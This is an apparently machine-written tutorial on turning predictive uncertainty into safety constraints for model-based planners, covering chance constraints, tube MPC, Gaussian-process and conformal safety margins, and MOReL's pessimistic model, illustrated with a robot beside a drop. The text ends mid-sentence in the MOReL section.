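# Safety Constraints from Predictive Uncertainty in Planning

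## What does a planner know about its own uncertainty?

A planner is a procedure that picks actions by predicting their consequences with a model and comparing them. Planners steer robots and cars and run the heating in buildings, and none of them has an exact model. A safety constraint from predictive uncertainty limits the planner according to how far off its predictions might be. Where the model is unreliable, a plan has to keep further away from anything dangerous, or score lower for coming close. Control engineers have long dealt with uncertain models, usually by deriving the model from physics and bounding its error in advance. Many planners now learn their models from data and have no such bound, so they have to estimate their error from the same data.

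### The planning loop

Suppose a robot drives along a path 1 m wide, with a drop on one side. Its *state* describes the situation at one moment, here position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command, such as a steering angle. A learned model predicts the next state from a state and an action. Researchers often call this kind of model a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of states for a sequence of actions. The number of steps in the rollout is the *horizon*. The designer also attaches a *reward* to each step, a number that is high when the robot makes progress.

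The planner proposes many action sequences, simulates each one in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes where the robot ends up, and starts over. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. The whole loop is a *policy*, which is any rule that assigns actions to states.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a typical current planner. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws action sequences at random, keeps the ones with the best scores, draws new ones close to those, and repeats. After three rounds, the robot executes the first block of the resulting plan, takes a new observation and plans again, using the old solution shifted forward by one block as the starting guess. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026)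 discards the old solution each time it replans, so that model errors do not accumulate.

### A budget for harm

Nothing in the loop so far mentions the drop. The designer could subtract points for a fall, but then the planner would weigh falls against progress. The usual alternative is to keep a second account. Each step carries a *cost* as well as a reward, a non-negative number that measures undesirable events, and the expected total has to stay within a budget d:

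maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward over one drive, C is the total cost, and E is the average over all random outcomes. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint and counts this one among the most popular, partly because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward.

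Suppose the cost is 1 for a drive that ends in a fall and 0 for any other. Then E[C] is the probability of a fall, and d = 0.01 allows one fall in a hundred drives. When costs accumulate, the average can stay within budget even if some episodes far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but the ten costly episodes each reach four times that budget. This also happens with trained policies. On one simulated navigation task, Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also made little progress on the task.

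### Chance and ignorance

Predictions go wrong for two different reasons. One is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself. A robot's wheels slip a little differently each time it crosses the same gravel, and more driving won't change that. The other is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce. If the robot has never driven on wet clay, for example, its model's predictions there are guesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, an influential planner built around models that capture both kinds of uncertainty.

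The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise argues that a model that tracks more variables can turn apparent noise into something learnable. Modeling the gravel stone by stone would do this for the robot's wheel slip. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the standard numerical measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that data can reduce.

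The rough distinction is still useful to a planner. If much of the uncertainty is epistemic, more driving on clay would reduce it, and the model's other predictions about clay deserve little trust. If much of it is aleatoric, the robot's plans have to allow for the scatter, because more data won't reduce it.

### Where the estimate comes from

A planner needs two numbers for each prediction, a mean and a spread. Two kinds of model commonly supply them.

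A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of (usually smooth) functions and keeps those that fit the data. The remaining functions all pass close to each observation and spread out farther from it. Suppose a robot is predicting its sideways drift along a path, and before any driving the model predicts a drift of 0 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot then measures a drift of exactly 5 cm at one spot. Let k be the assumed correlation between the drift there and the drift at another spot, falling from 1 towards 0 with distance. At the other spot, the new mean is 5k cm and the new standard deviation is 10√(1 − k²) cm. With a common choice of correlation (a bell curve with a length scale of 1 m), k is 0.98 at a distance of 20 cm, so the prediction there is 4.9 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At a distance of 2 m, k is 0.14, so the prediction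 is 0.7 cm with a standard deviation of 9.9 cm, close to what it was before the measurement.

Gaussian processes do well with little data, but Chua and colleagues point out that they scale badly to problems with many variables. They also point out that the usual smoothness assumption is a poor fit for abrupt changes such as a robot making contact with an object. The edge of a drop is also an abrupt change, so the assumption fits it poorly too.

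The other common source is an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task. PETS uses five neural networks. Each one trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement, and each outputs a mean and a variance. As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains, a member's own variance estimates the aleatoric part, and disagreement between members measures the epistemic part. An invented example for the robot, one rollout step ahead:

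| Surface | Distance from the edge predicted by the five members (m) | Mean (m) | Standard deviation across members (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete, many past drives | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| Wet clay, no past drives | 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The mean predictions for concrete and clay are identical, so a planner that used only the mean would treat the two surfaces alike. The data force the ensemble members to agree on concrete, but nothing forces them to agree on clay. If every member also reports random scatter of 0.05 m, the squares of the scatter and the disagreement add, so the total standard deviation is 0.05 m on concrete and about 0.21 m on clay. A single network is not enough because its reported variance covers only the scatter, and Chua and colleagues warn that this variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training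 data.

A rollout has many steps, so the planner has to propagate uncertainty from each step to the next. PETS simulates many copies of the robot from the current state, and in one variant each copy keeps the same ensemble member until the end of the horizon. The spread of the copies at step ten then measures the uncertainty about the robot's state at that step.

### What "hard" means

The robot's path is 1 m wide, and its predicted distance from the edge has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, roughly the figure for clay. We treat the robot as a point and assume its prediction error is normally distributed. A plan that runs down the middle of the path keeps the robot a predicted 0.5 m from the edge, or 2.5 standard deviations, so the chance that it is over the edge at any given step is 0.6%. Along the far side, 1 m from the edge, the chance is still about one in 3.5 million.

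A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever the reward for breaking it. Violating a *soft constraint* lowers a plan's score but does not rule the plan out. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form of soft constraint, which lets the planner exceed a limit but adds a penalty for the excess. *ElastiQP* (2026), a paper on a solver for robot control, compares softening a hard constraint to replacing an infinite wall with a ramp.

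Unfortunately the literature uses "hard" for at least three different things, and some apparent disagreements about methods are only disagreements about the word.

In one use, a "hard" constraint is one that is *never violated*. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, require that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state be zero, and they regard a CMDP with a positive budget as suited to soft constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly calls a constraint hard when its threshold equals the lowest achievable cost. Taken literally, this leaves the robot no acceptable plan on the path, since a one in 3.5 million chance of violation is not zero. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that where chance is involved, the probability of a violation can rarely reach zero. To promise "never",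 a designer has to assume that the error has a limit, say 0.4 m, and the promise depends on that assumption being correct.

In another use, a constraint may be violated with at most a stated probability. This is a chance constraint, such as "the risk of falling must be at most 1%". *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) uses the term "hard safety chance constraints", *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) calls chance constraints soft, and Brunke and colleagues place them on a separate level between hard and soft. It also matters whether the probability covers a single step or the whole horizon. The middle of the path meets a 1% limit at a single step, but over ten steps the risks can add up to as much as 6%. The same plan may therefore fail the version in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*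 (2026), which bounds the probability of leaving the safe set at any time within the horizon. A CMDP budget can be set tightly enough to imply a limit of this kind, but the two are not generally equivalent.

In the remaining use, "hard" means *not tradable inside the optimisation*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that a hard constraint "must be satisfied by every accepted solution". This sense covers what the planner may trade for reward and doesn't specify how often harm occurs. A 1% chance constraint is hard in this sense if the planner can't accept a 1.1% risk for any amount of progress. The CMDP budget is also hard in this sense, although Brunke and colleagues classify it as soft.

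From here on, a "hard" constraint is one that cannot be traded off, though the condition itself may be a probability. This sense is the most useful for planning because the designer controls whether a constraint can be traded off, but it guarantees the least about what happens in the world. The planner checks the constraint inside its model, so a plan that passes can still send the robot over the edge if the model is wrong.

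The designer must also choose which of the plausible models the planner should use. *Pessimistic planning* judges a plan by its worst outcome among these models, and *optimistic planning* by its best. On wet clay, a pessimistic planner uses a distance of 0.2 m from the edge, and an optimistic one uses 0.8 m. A planner can also combine the two, like the one in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), which is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty.

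### Model exploitation

Planning with the average prediction and relying on replanning to correct errors would be simpler, but it allows *model exploitation*, a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This happens because a search for high scores also finds overestimates. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports an example from a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it, and no improvement in the search could have fixed that error.

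Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that more search can make plans worse. They gave a planner 148 navigation problems, each with a door between two rooms, and executed its current plan after every round of search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The effect is not universal. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, and the other six failed at most 8%.

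Theory gives a reason to expect some exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the opposite. For problems with finitely many states, the paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, any model that fails to reproduce the true ranking must reverse some pair of policies outright, provided the set of policies is rich enough. The proof does not show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. The paper also bounds the size of any reversal. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 1%. A planner that looks about 10 steps ahead then faces a reversal of at most 1 point out of a possible 10. At 100 steps the bound is 100 points out of a possible 100, so it rules nothing out, though the actual reversal may be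 far smaller.

Engineers ordinarily deal with prediction errors by replanning, which replaces predictions with observations at every step, and by retraining the model on its mistakes. In the cube task, the researchers trained the model on the planner's failures, and with one of their two world models, success on the harder goals rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. But both remedies need a failure that the robot can survive. A robot that misses a cube loses a few seconds, whereas one that has gone over the edge can't recover by replanning. *SAFER* (2026), on autonomous driving, raises the same objection to planners that explore optimistically wherever the model is uncertain, because in driving that amounts to seeking out failures.

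## How does an uncertain prediction become a safety margin?

Near a drop, the planner has to allow for its errors in advance. The simplest way is to keep every plan some extra distance from the edge. This distance is the *safety margin*. Engineers call this *constraint tightening* because the planner uses a stricter limit than the real one.

### From a probability to a distance

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be m metres from the edge, with a standard deviation of σ, and that its errors follow a normal distribution. The true distance is then m + σZ, where Z is a random number from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot is over the edge if this distance is negative, which means that Z is below −m/σ. The designer accepts a risk of at most δ. Let z be the normal quantile, the value that Z exceeds with probability δ. The distribution is symmetric,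 so Z also falls below −z with probability δ, and the risk stays within the limit exactly when m/σ is at least z:

m ≥ zσ

The chance constraint has become an ordinary limit on the predicted distance, which a planner can check like any other. With σ = 0.2 m, roughly the figure for wet clay, the margins are:

| Accepted risk at one step | z | Margin (m) | Usable width of the 1 m path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
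| 5% | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

On dry concrete, where σ is 0.05 m, the 1% margin is only 0.12 m. The method is much older than learned models. Charnes and Cooper described it in 1959 in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, which covers planning over time under uncertainty and works through an industrial example.

Cutting the risk fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, less than doubles the margin. The margin grows this slowly only because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. If the designer knows the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the best general bound (Cantelli's inequality) requires a margin of 9.95 standard deviations for a 1% risk, which is 1.99 m, twice the width of the path. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, design a controller for this situation,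 where the noise can have any distribution within a known bound on its variance.

### Margins over a whole drive

Designers usually limit the risk of a whole drive with the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the risk over ten steps below 1%, the designer can allow 0.1% at each step. If σ stays at 0.2 m, the margin rises from 0.47 m to 0.62 m. (An uneven division of the risk can cost less.)

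The union bound holds no matter how the errors at different steps depend on each other, but it can make the margin larger than necessary. If the robot's error is the same at all ten steps, the risk over the drive equals the risk at a single step, so the extra 0.15 m isn't needed.

In practice σ changes from step to step. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and nothing corrects it. Variances add, so after k steps σ is 0.1√k m. By the fifth step the 1% margin is 0.52 m, which rules out even the middle of the path. By the nineteenth step the margin is wider than the path. After 25 steps σ is 0.5 m and the margin is 1.16 m, or 1.68 m if the designer divides the 1% over the 25 steps. A planner with a 25-step horizon therefore finds no admissible plan for driving along the path.

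Even this calculation is too optimistic for a learned model. It assumes independent errors, which partly cancel, so σ grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Epistemic errors tend to repeat. For example, a model trained without data from wet clay may underestimate the robot's sideways slip by the same amount at every step, so the errors add up without cancelling. If that unknown constant offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 m per step, σ after 25 steps is 2.5 m instead of 0.5 m.

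Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, showed that common ways of predicting with Gaussian processes wrongly treat errors at successive steps as independent. They simulated 20,000 trajectories of a simple system that keeps 95% of its state at each step and adds an unknown term. In one version the term is constant, and in the other it is redrawn at every step. The two versions look identical one step ahead, but in the long run the constant term contributes a spread of 20 times its standard deviation, and the redrawn term only 3.2 times. A method that assumes independence gives 3.2 in both cases. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also concluded that earlier work had wrongly assumed successive predicted states to be independent.

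The remedy is to use one possible model of the dynamics for a whole rollout. One variant of PETS does this by having each simulated copy of the robot keep the same ensemble member. With a Gaussian process, the planner can draw each new state to be consistent with the states already drawn, but the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reviews approximations that need less computation because they sample from a simplified version of the process.

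### Planning with feedback

The predictions so far assume that the robot carries out a fixed list of steering commands without checking its position. A real robot detects that it has drifted and steers back. If the planner leaves these future corrections out of its predictions, it protects against errors that will never build up.

Planning with feedback includes the robot's corrections in the rollout. Each action becomes a planned action plus a correction proportional to the robot's deviation from the predicted state. Suppose the correction removes half of the deviation at every step, and each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The standard deviation of the robot's position then settles at 0.12 m instead of growing without limit, and a margin of 0.27 m meets the 1% limit at any single step, however far ahead. If the error is instead a constant offset, the standard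 deviation settles at 0.2 m, which requires a margin of 0.47 m, and the path has room for either margin.

Control engineers usually develop this idea for disturbances with a known maximum size. Around the planned trajectory they construct a *tube*, a sequence of regions that the real trajectory cannot leave. If the largest error in one step is w and feedback shrinks a deviation by a factor ρ, the tube's half-width s changes from step to step as follows:

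next s = ρs + w

*A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) uses a recursion of this form. As long as ρ is below 1 and w is constant, the half-width never exceeds w/(1 − ρ). If errors are at most 0.2 m and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 0.4 m. The planner can then use the simple model without disturbances and keep the middle of the tube at least 0.4 m from the edge.

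*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) gives an example with a position and a velocity, each subject to a disturbance of up to 0.5 at every step. Without feedback, these disturbances could shift the position by as much as 115.5 by the end of the 21-step horizon, though the position limit is only 1.85. With the paper's feedback rule, the shift never exceeds 0.925, so the planner works with half the original limit.

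However, the feedback corrections in this example can use up to 0.88 of the 2.4 units of available control, so the planner must leave that much unused. A robot that needs full steering lock to follow its planned route can't turn any more sharply to correct an error.

### Every disturbance, or all but a few

A tube of this kind enforces a *robust constraint*, which must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. A chance constraint doesn't have to hold for the least likely disturbances. The robust constraint requires only a bound on the errors, while the chance constraint requires their probability distribution instead.

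Suppose the designer takes three standard deviations, 0.3 m, as the largest possible error in one step. With feedback that halves deviations, the robust margin is 0.6 m, more than twice the 0.27 m of the chance constraint. The robust margin allows for an error of 0.3 m towards the drop at every step. If the errors are independent and normal, such a run practically never occurs. But if the model is biased, the designer should expect errors in the same direction. The robust margin covers them, whereas the chance constraint does so only if the designer has modelled the bias.

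The weak point is the 0.3 m bound, which normally distributed errors would exceed in the direction of the drop about once in 740 steps. Köhler and Zeilinger argue for chance constraints on the grounds that a worst-case bound can be overly conservative or unavailable. For a learned model, unavailability is usually the more serious problem, because nobody has derived a maximum error for surfaces the robot has not driven on.

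### A plan for when planning fails

A planner that replans at every step needs to find an admissible plan each time. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, define *recursive feasibility* as the guarantee that the planning problem will always have a solution. Safety margins alone do not provide this guarantee. Suppose a robot plans ten steps ahead and drives fast towards a bend eleven steps away. All ten predicted states keep the required distance from the edge, so the plan is admissible. One step later, the plan reaches the bend, but the robot is moving too fast to take it. No admissible plan exists, so the solver returns an error while the robot is still moving.

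The standard solution requires the plan's final state to lie in a known *safe set*, a region where a simple backup controller can keep the robot forever. For the robot, this could mean standing still in the middle of the path. If the planner finds no new plan at the next step, the robot can carry out the rest of the old plan and then switch to the backup controller. An admissible plan therefore still exists, and the same argument applies at every step. The backup has to be part of every plan from the start because the robot could otherwise pass the point where braking would still stop it in time.

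This argument works when disturbances have a known bound. A normal distribution has no such bound, so a large enough error, though very unlikely, can leave the robot in a state from which no admissible plan exists. A chance constraint permits such errors, so a naive implementation can lose feasibility during operation, as Köhler and Zeilinger point out. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) states that with unbounded disturbances it is generally impossible to ensure recursive feasibility while guaranteeing that the constraints hold at every moment. The paper keeps the problem solvable by letting the risk limit change over time.

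Köhler and Zeilinger keep the limit but change where the prediction starts. In the basic version of their scheme, the planner checks the chance constraint as seen from the beginning of the drive. Later measurements can influence the objective but not the constraint, so an unlucky disturbance cannot make the old plan inadmissible, and the scheme is recursively feasible. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the 1% limit applies to the risk at each step as judged from the start. A robot that has since slid to within 0.1 m of the edge may face a much higher risk at its next step without violating the constraint. The scheme also assumes that the designer knows the dynamics, so it covers random disturbances but not unknown dynamics on clay.

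### Gaussian processes inside the planner

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) applies chance constraints to a rough physical model combined with a Gaussian process that learns the physical model's errors. At each step of a rollout, the planner computes a mean and a variance for the state and applies the rule m ≥ zσ. It measures σ at right angles to the boundary, so uncertainty about how far along the path the robot has travelled doesn't add to the margin.

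A Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the next state if the current state is known exactly. After the first step of the rollout, the current state is itself uncertain, so the distribution of the following state is no longer normal. Hewing and colleagues compare three ways of approximating it with a normal one. The crudest evaluates the process at the mean predicted state and ignores how errors in the state affect the output. Another also uses the local slope of the learned function. The most computationally demanding matches the true mean and variance exactly, but even this does not capture the distribution's full shape. All three treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent, so the planner can understate the effect of a persistent error. The paper describes its approximations as practical ones "at the cost of strict guarantees".

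The first test was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to raise its pitch to 30° and later to 45° without falling more than 10° below the target angle. The planner began with no real data on water friction and learned as it went, with the risk of violating each constraint limited to 2.28% (two standard deviations). A comparison controller used a linear model, ignored uncertainty and treated the angle limit as a soft constraint. It broke the limit at both changes of target, while the planner that accounted for uncertainty kept within it much better.

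The other test used real miniature race cars, with a new plan every 20 milliseconds. Hewing and colleagues first drove with the physical model alone and then added a Gaussian process trained on 325 data points from those laps:

| | Physical model only | With Gaussian process and margins |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time (s) | 10.32 | 9.61 |
| Fastest lap (s) | 9.65 | 9.27 |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
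| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car with margins was faster and also hit the track boundaries less. However, the experiment changed the model and the margins at the same time, and the prediction error fell by more than half, so the result doesn't show whether the margins themselves slowed the car. The margins were also thin. They corresponded to a region that contains the car with a probability of only 39%, and the planner applied them to only the first 20 of its 30 steps. Because its rollouts contained no feedback, full margins over the whole horizon would have taken up much more of the track. The result is good evidence that a learned model with modest margins can run on fast hardware, but the experiment didn't test a 1% guarantee.

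Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, set out to recover the strict guarantee. Their method, SafeMPC, replaces the approximate normal distributions with ellipsoids that are deliberately too large. It assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth in a precise sense, with a known limit on its complexity. Under this assumption, for a suitable β, the true function lies within β standard deviations of the Gaussian process's mean at every point simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner starts with an ellipsoid of possible current states and computes another that contains every possible next state, enlarging it to allow for the model's error and the error from approximating a curved function with a straight line. Each ellipsoid must fit inside the constraints, and the last must also fit inside a safe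 set.

The guarantee covers all steps jointly and holds without a union bound or an assumption of independence. Every ellipsoid in every plan is correct if the band of β standard deviations contains the true function, but all of them may be wrong together if it does not. When the solver finds no plan, SafeMPC continues with the previous plan, followed by the backup controller. The paper's main theorem is that, with this fallback, a system starting in the safe set satisfies its constraints for all time with probability at least 1 − δ.

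Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while it collected informative data. The motor was too weak to recover from large angles. With a horizon of one step, the pendulum could move only one step outside its safe set and soon stopped collecting new information. A horizon of four steps gave the best results. With five, the final ellipsoid grew so large that it rarely fitted into the safe set, and the planner became too cautious. Results improved in nearly all settings when the planner also made a separate plan for performance that shared only its first action with the safe return plan. The theoretical value of β can be very conservative, so the experiments used a fixed value of 2 instead, which means the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

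Later work tries to reduce this conservatism by sampling. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws a finite number of complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and propagates each one, so errors that persist from step to step are kept in the predictions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a plan that is safe under enough such samples is also safe under the true dynamics with high probability. The number of samples the proof requires is again a worst case, and far fewer were enough in the experiments. Other designers relax the constraints instead. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), which deals with batch processes, chance constraints were too restrictive while data were sparse, so the controller treats some of them as soft,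 and the guarantee no longer covers those.

### Margins from held-out errors

*Split conformal prediction* computes a margin from the model's errors on data held out from training. Unlike the previous margins, it doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty or on assumptions about the function the model is learning.

For the robot, the procedure could go as follows. The designer trains the model and then leaves it unchanged. The robot makes 99 further drives, and for each one the designer records a single number, the largest gap between predicted and actual position at any step. This number is the *score* of the drive. The designer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. For a failure rate of α with n drives, the margin is the score in position k, where

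k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 99 and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.31 m, the planner keeps 0.31 m from the edge.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives a short proof. If the next drive and the 99 old ones all come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the robot stays within 0.31 m of its prediction throughout the drive. This holds for any error distribution and any model, although a bad model produces large scores and therefore a wide margin. Because the score is the largest error of an entire drive, the margin covers every step without a union bound. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*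 (2026) instead computes a separate margin for each prediction step. These margins can be narrow for the near future, but each one holds only for its own step.

Stricter limits on the failure rate require more held-out drives. A 5% limit requires at least 19, a 1% limit 99, and a 0.1% limit 999. With fewer drives, k is larger than n, and the method can justify only an infinite margin.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the old drives and the new one doesn't change their joint probability. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) states this condition formally. Independent drives under the same conditions satisfy it, but it fails if the 99 drives were on concrete and the next is on clay. It can also fail because the margin changes the planner's choices, so the robot may now drive along routes that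 it rarely took during calibration. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which uses the same kind of whole-run score, therefore requires the calibration runs and the new run to come from the same closed-loop process. Some conformal methods adjust the margin during operation, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) widens it to allow for changed environments.

Even with exchangeability, the 95% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over situations. Suppose nine drives in ten are on concrete and one in ten is on clay. A margin that always suffices on concrete but fails on half of the clay drives fails on 5% of all drives, which still meets the 95% guarantee. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that the standard method gives the same margin everywhere, although a model's uncertainty may vary greatly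 from place to place. The robot therefore gets an unnecessarily wide margin on concrete and a dangerously narrow one on clay.

The other average is over possible sets of calibration drives. A designer has only one set, which may happen to contain unusually easy drives. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the true success rate for a given set follows a known Beta distribution. For the robot's 99 drives, this distribution has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About one set in forty produces a margin with a true failure rate above 10%.

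A conformal margin also does not ensure that the planner will find a plan. The safety theorem for repeated planning in *When Environments Shift* assumes that the planning problem has a solution at every step. A designer who wants recursive feasibility still needs a safe set and a backup.

### Conformal tightening put to the test

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the method to complete planning problems, each with a start, a goal region, obstacles and a time limit. The planner has only an approximate model, and the robot executes the planned actions without feedback.

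Their score has to account for model exploitation, since a planner could pick an unusual plan for which the model is badly wrong. Errors measured only on typical plans would miss this. So the score of a problem is the largest deviation between predicted and true positions at any step of *any* plan that solves the problem according to the model. The conformal procedure turns the scores from a set of calibration problems into a radius q. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by q, shrinks the goal region by q and solves the resulting problem as if the model were exact.

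The theorem states that a plan that solves the tightened problem in the model also solves the original problem on the true system, with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the true trajectory stays within q of the predicted one with that probability, whichever plan the planner picks. Since the predicted trajectory keeps at least q from every obstacle and ends at least q inside the goal region, the true one then avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. The probability is again an average, here over the distribution of planning problems, and Natraj and colleagues stress that it is not a guarantee for each task.

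They tested the method in simulation on two systems. One was a simple car that drove between 5% and 20% more slowly than its model predicted. At 20%, the car ends a planned straight run of 15 units 3 units short, which is more than half the goal region's radius of 5. The other was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a neural network as its model and random disturbances that were absent from the network's training data. For each version of the true system, they used 100 problems for calibration and another 100 for testing, and they set the promised success rate between 30% and 90%.

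When the promised rate was 30%, about 80% of the quadrotor's executed plans reached the goal without a collision, and when it was 90%, all of them did. Planning with the same model but no margin succeeded on about 55% of the same problems. The car also completed its task more often than promised at every level, and more often than it did without a margin. Success rates above the promised rate are unsurprising, because a robot can stray further than q from its prediction without hitting anything.

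The improvement over unprotected planning is large, and the method works with any planner that can respect the enlarged obstacles. But the tested levels are modest for a robot beside a drop, since a 90% guarantee allows one failure in ten. With 100 calibration problems, a 99% guarantee would set q to the largest deviation observed, and no finite q would give a 99.9% guarantee. Even a run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

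The experiments also depart from the theorem because nobody can execute every plan that solves a problem. Natraj and colleagues instead approximated the worst deviation using ten plans per problem. This is the most important departure for model exploitation, because a planner that searches harder than the one that produced those ten plans, or searches differently, could find a plan with a larger error.

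Finally, the success rates count only the problems for which the planner returned a plan. As the promised rate rises, q grows, the free space shrinks, and the planner finds a solution less often within its search limit. Finding no plan may be harmless for the robot on the path, since it can stay where it is. But the guarantee is for the average over all problems, not the average over those with a returned plan. If failures are allowed on 10% of all problems and the planner returns a plan for only half of them, all of the failures could be in that half, and one in five executed plans could fail without violating the guarantee. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives the same caveat for its own conformal guarantee.

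## When should a planner be barred from states its model does not know?

A safety margin protects against hazards that the designer has named. The robot on the path keeps its distance from the edge because someone wrote the edge into the constraints. No margin applies to an unrecorded soft patch in the wet clay further along, so if the model wrongly predicts firm ground there, the planner will send the robot across it. A designer who can't list every hazard can instead count high epistemic uncertainty as a failure in itself, and forbid plans that enter states where that uncertainty is high.

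### MOReL and the HALT state

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm has to find a good policy from a fixed set of past data. The algorithm cannot collect new data to retrain the model on its mistakes, so model exploitation goes uncorrected. MOReL learns a model from the data, alters it so that entering an unfamiliar state always leads to a bad outcome, and then searches for the best policy in the altered model.

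The alteration starts with a detector that labels each pair of a state and an action as known or unknown. In the theory, a pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is at most α, which means that the probability of any event differs by at most α between the two. With α = 0.01, a slide towards the edge is at most one percentage point more likely than the model predicts. All other pairs are unknown, including those where the model is right but the designer cannot guarantee it. Because the labels apply to pairs, moving slowly over gravel can be known while braking hard on the same gravel is unknown.

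The altered model makes the same predictions as the learned one on known pairs. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which no action leads out of and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a *pessimistic Markov decision process*. Older algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX also split states into known and unknown, but not to make the planner pessimistic.

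### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem compares a policy's value in the pessimistic model, P, with its true value, V. Value here means expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Rewards lie between −R and R, and the theorem sets κ = R. For every policy,

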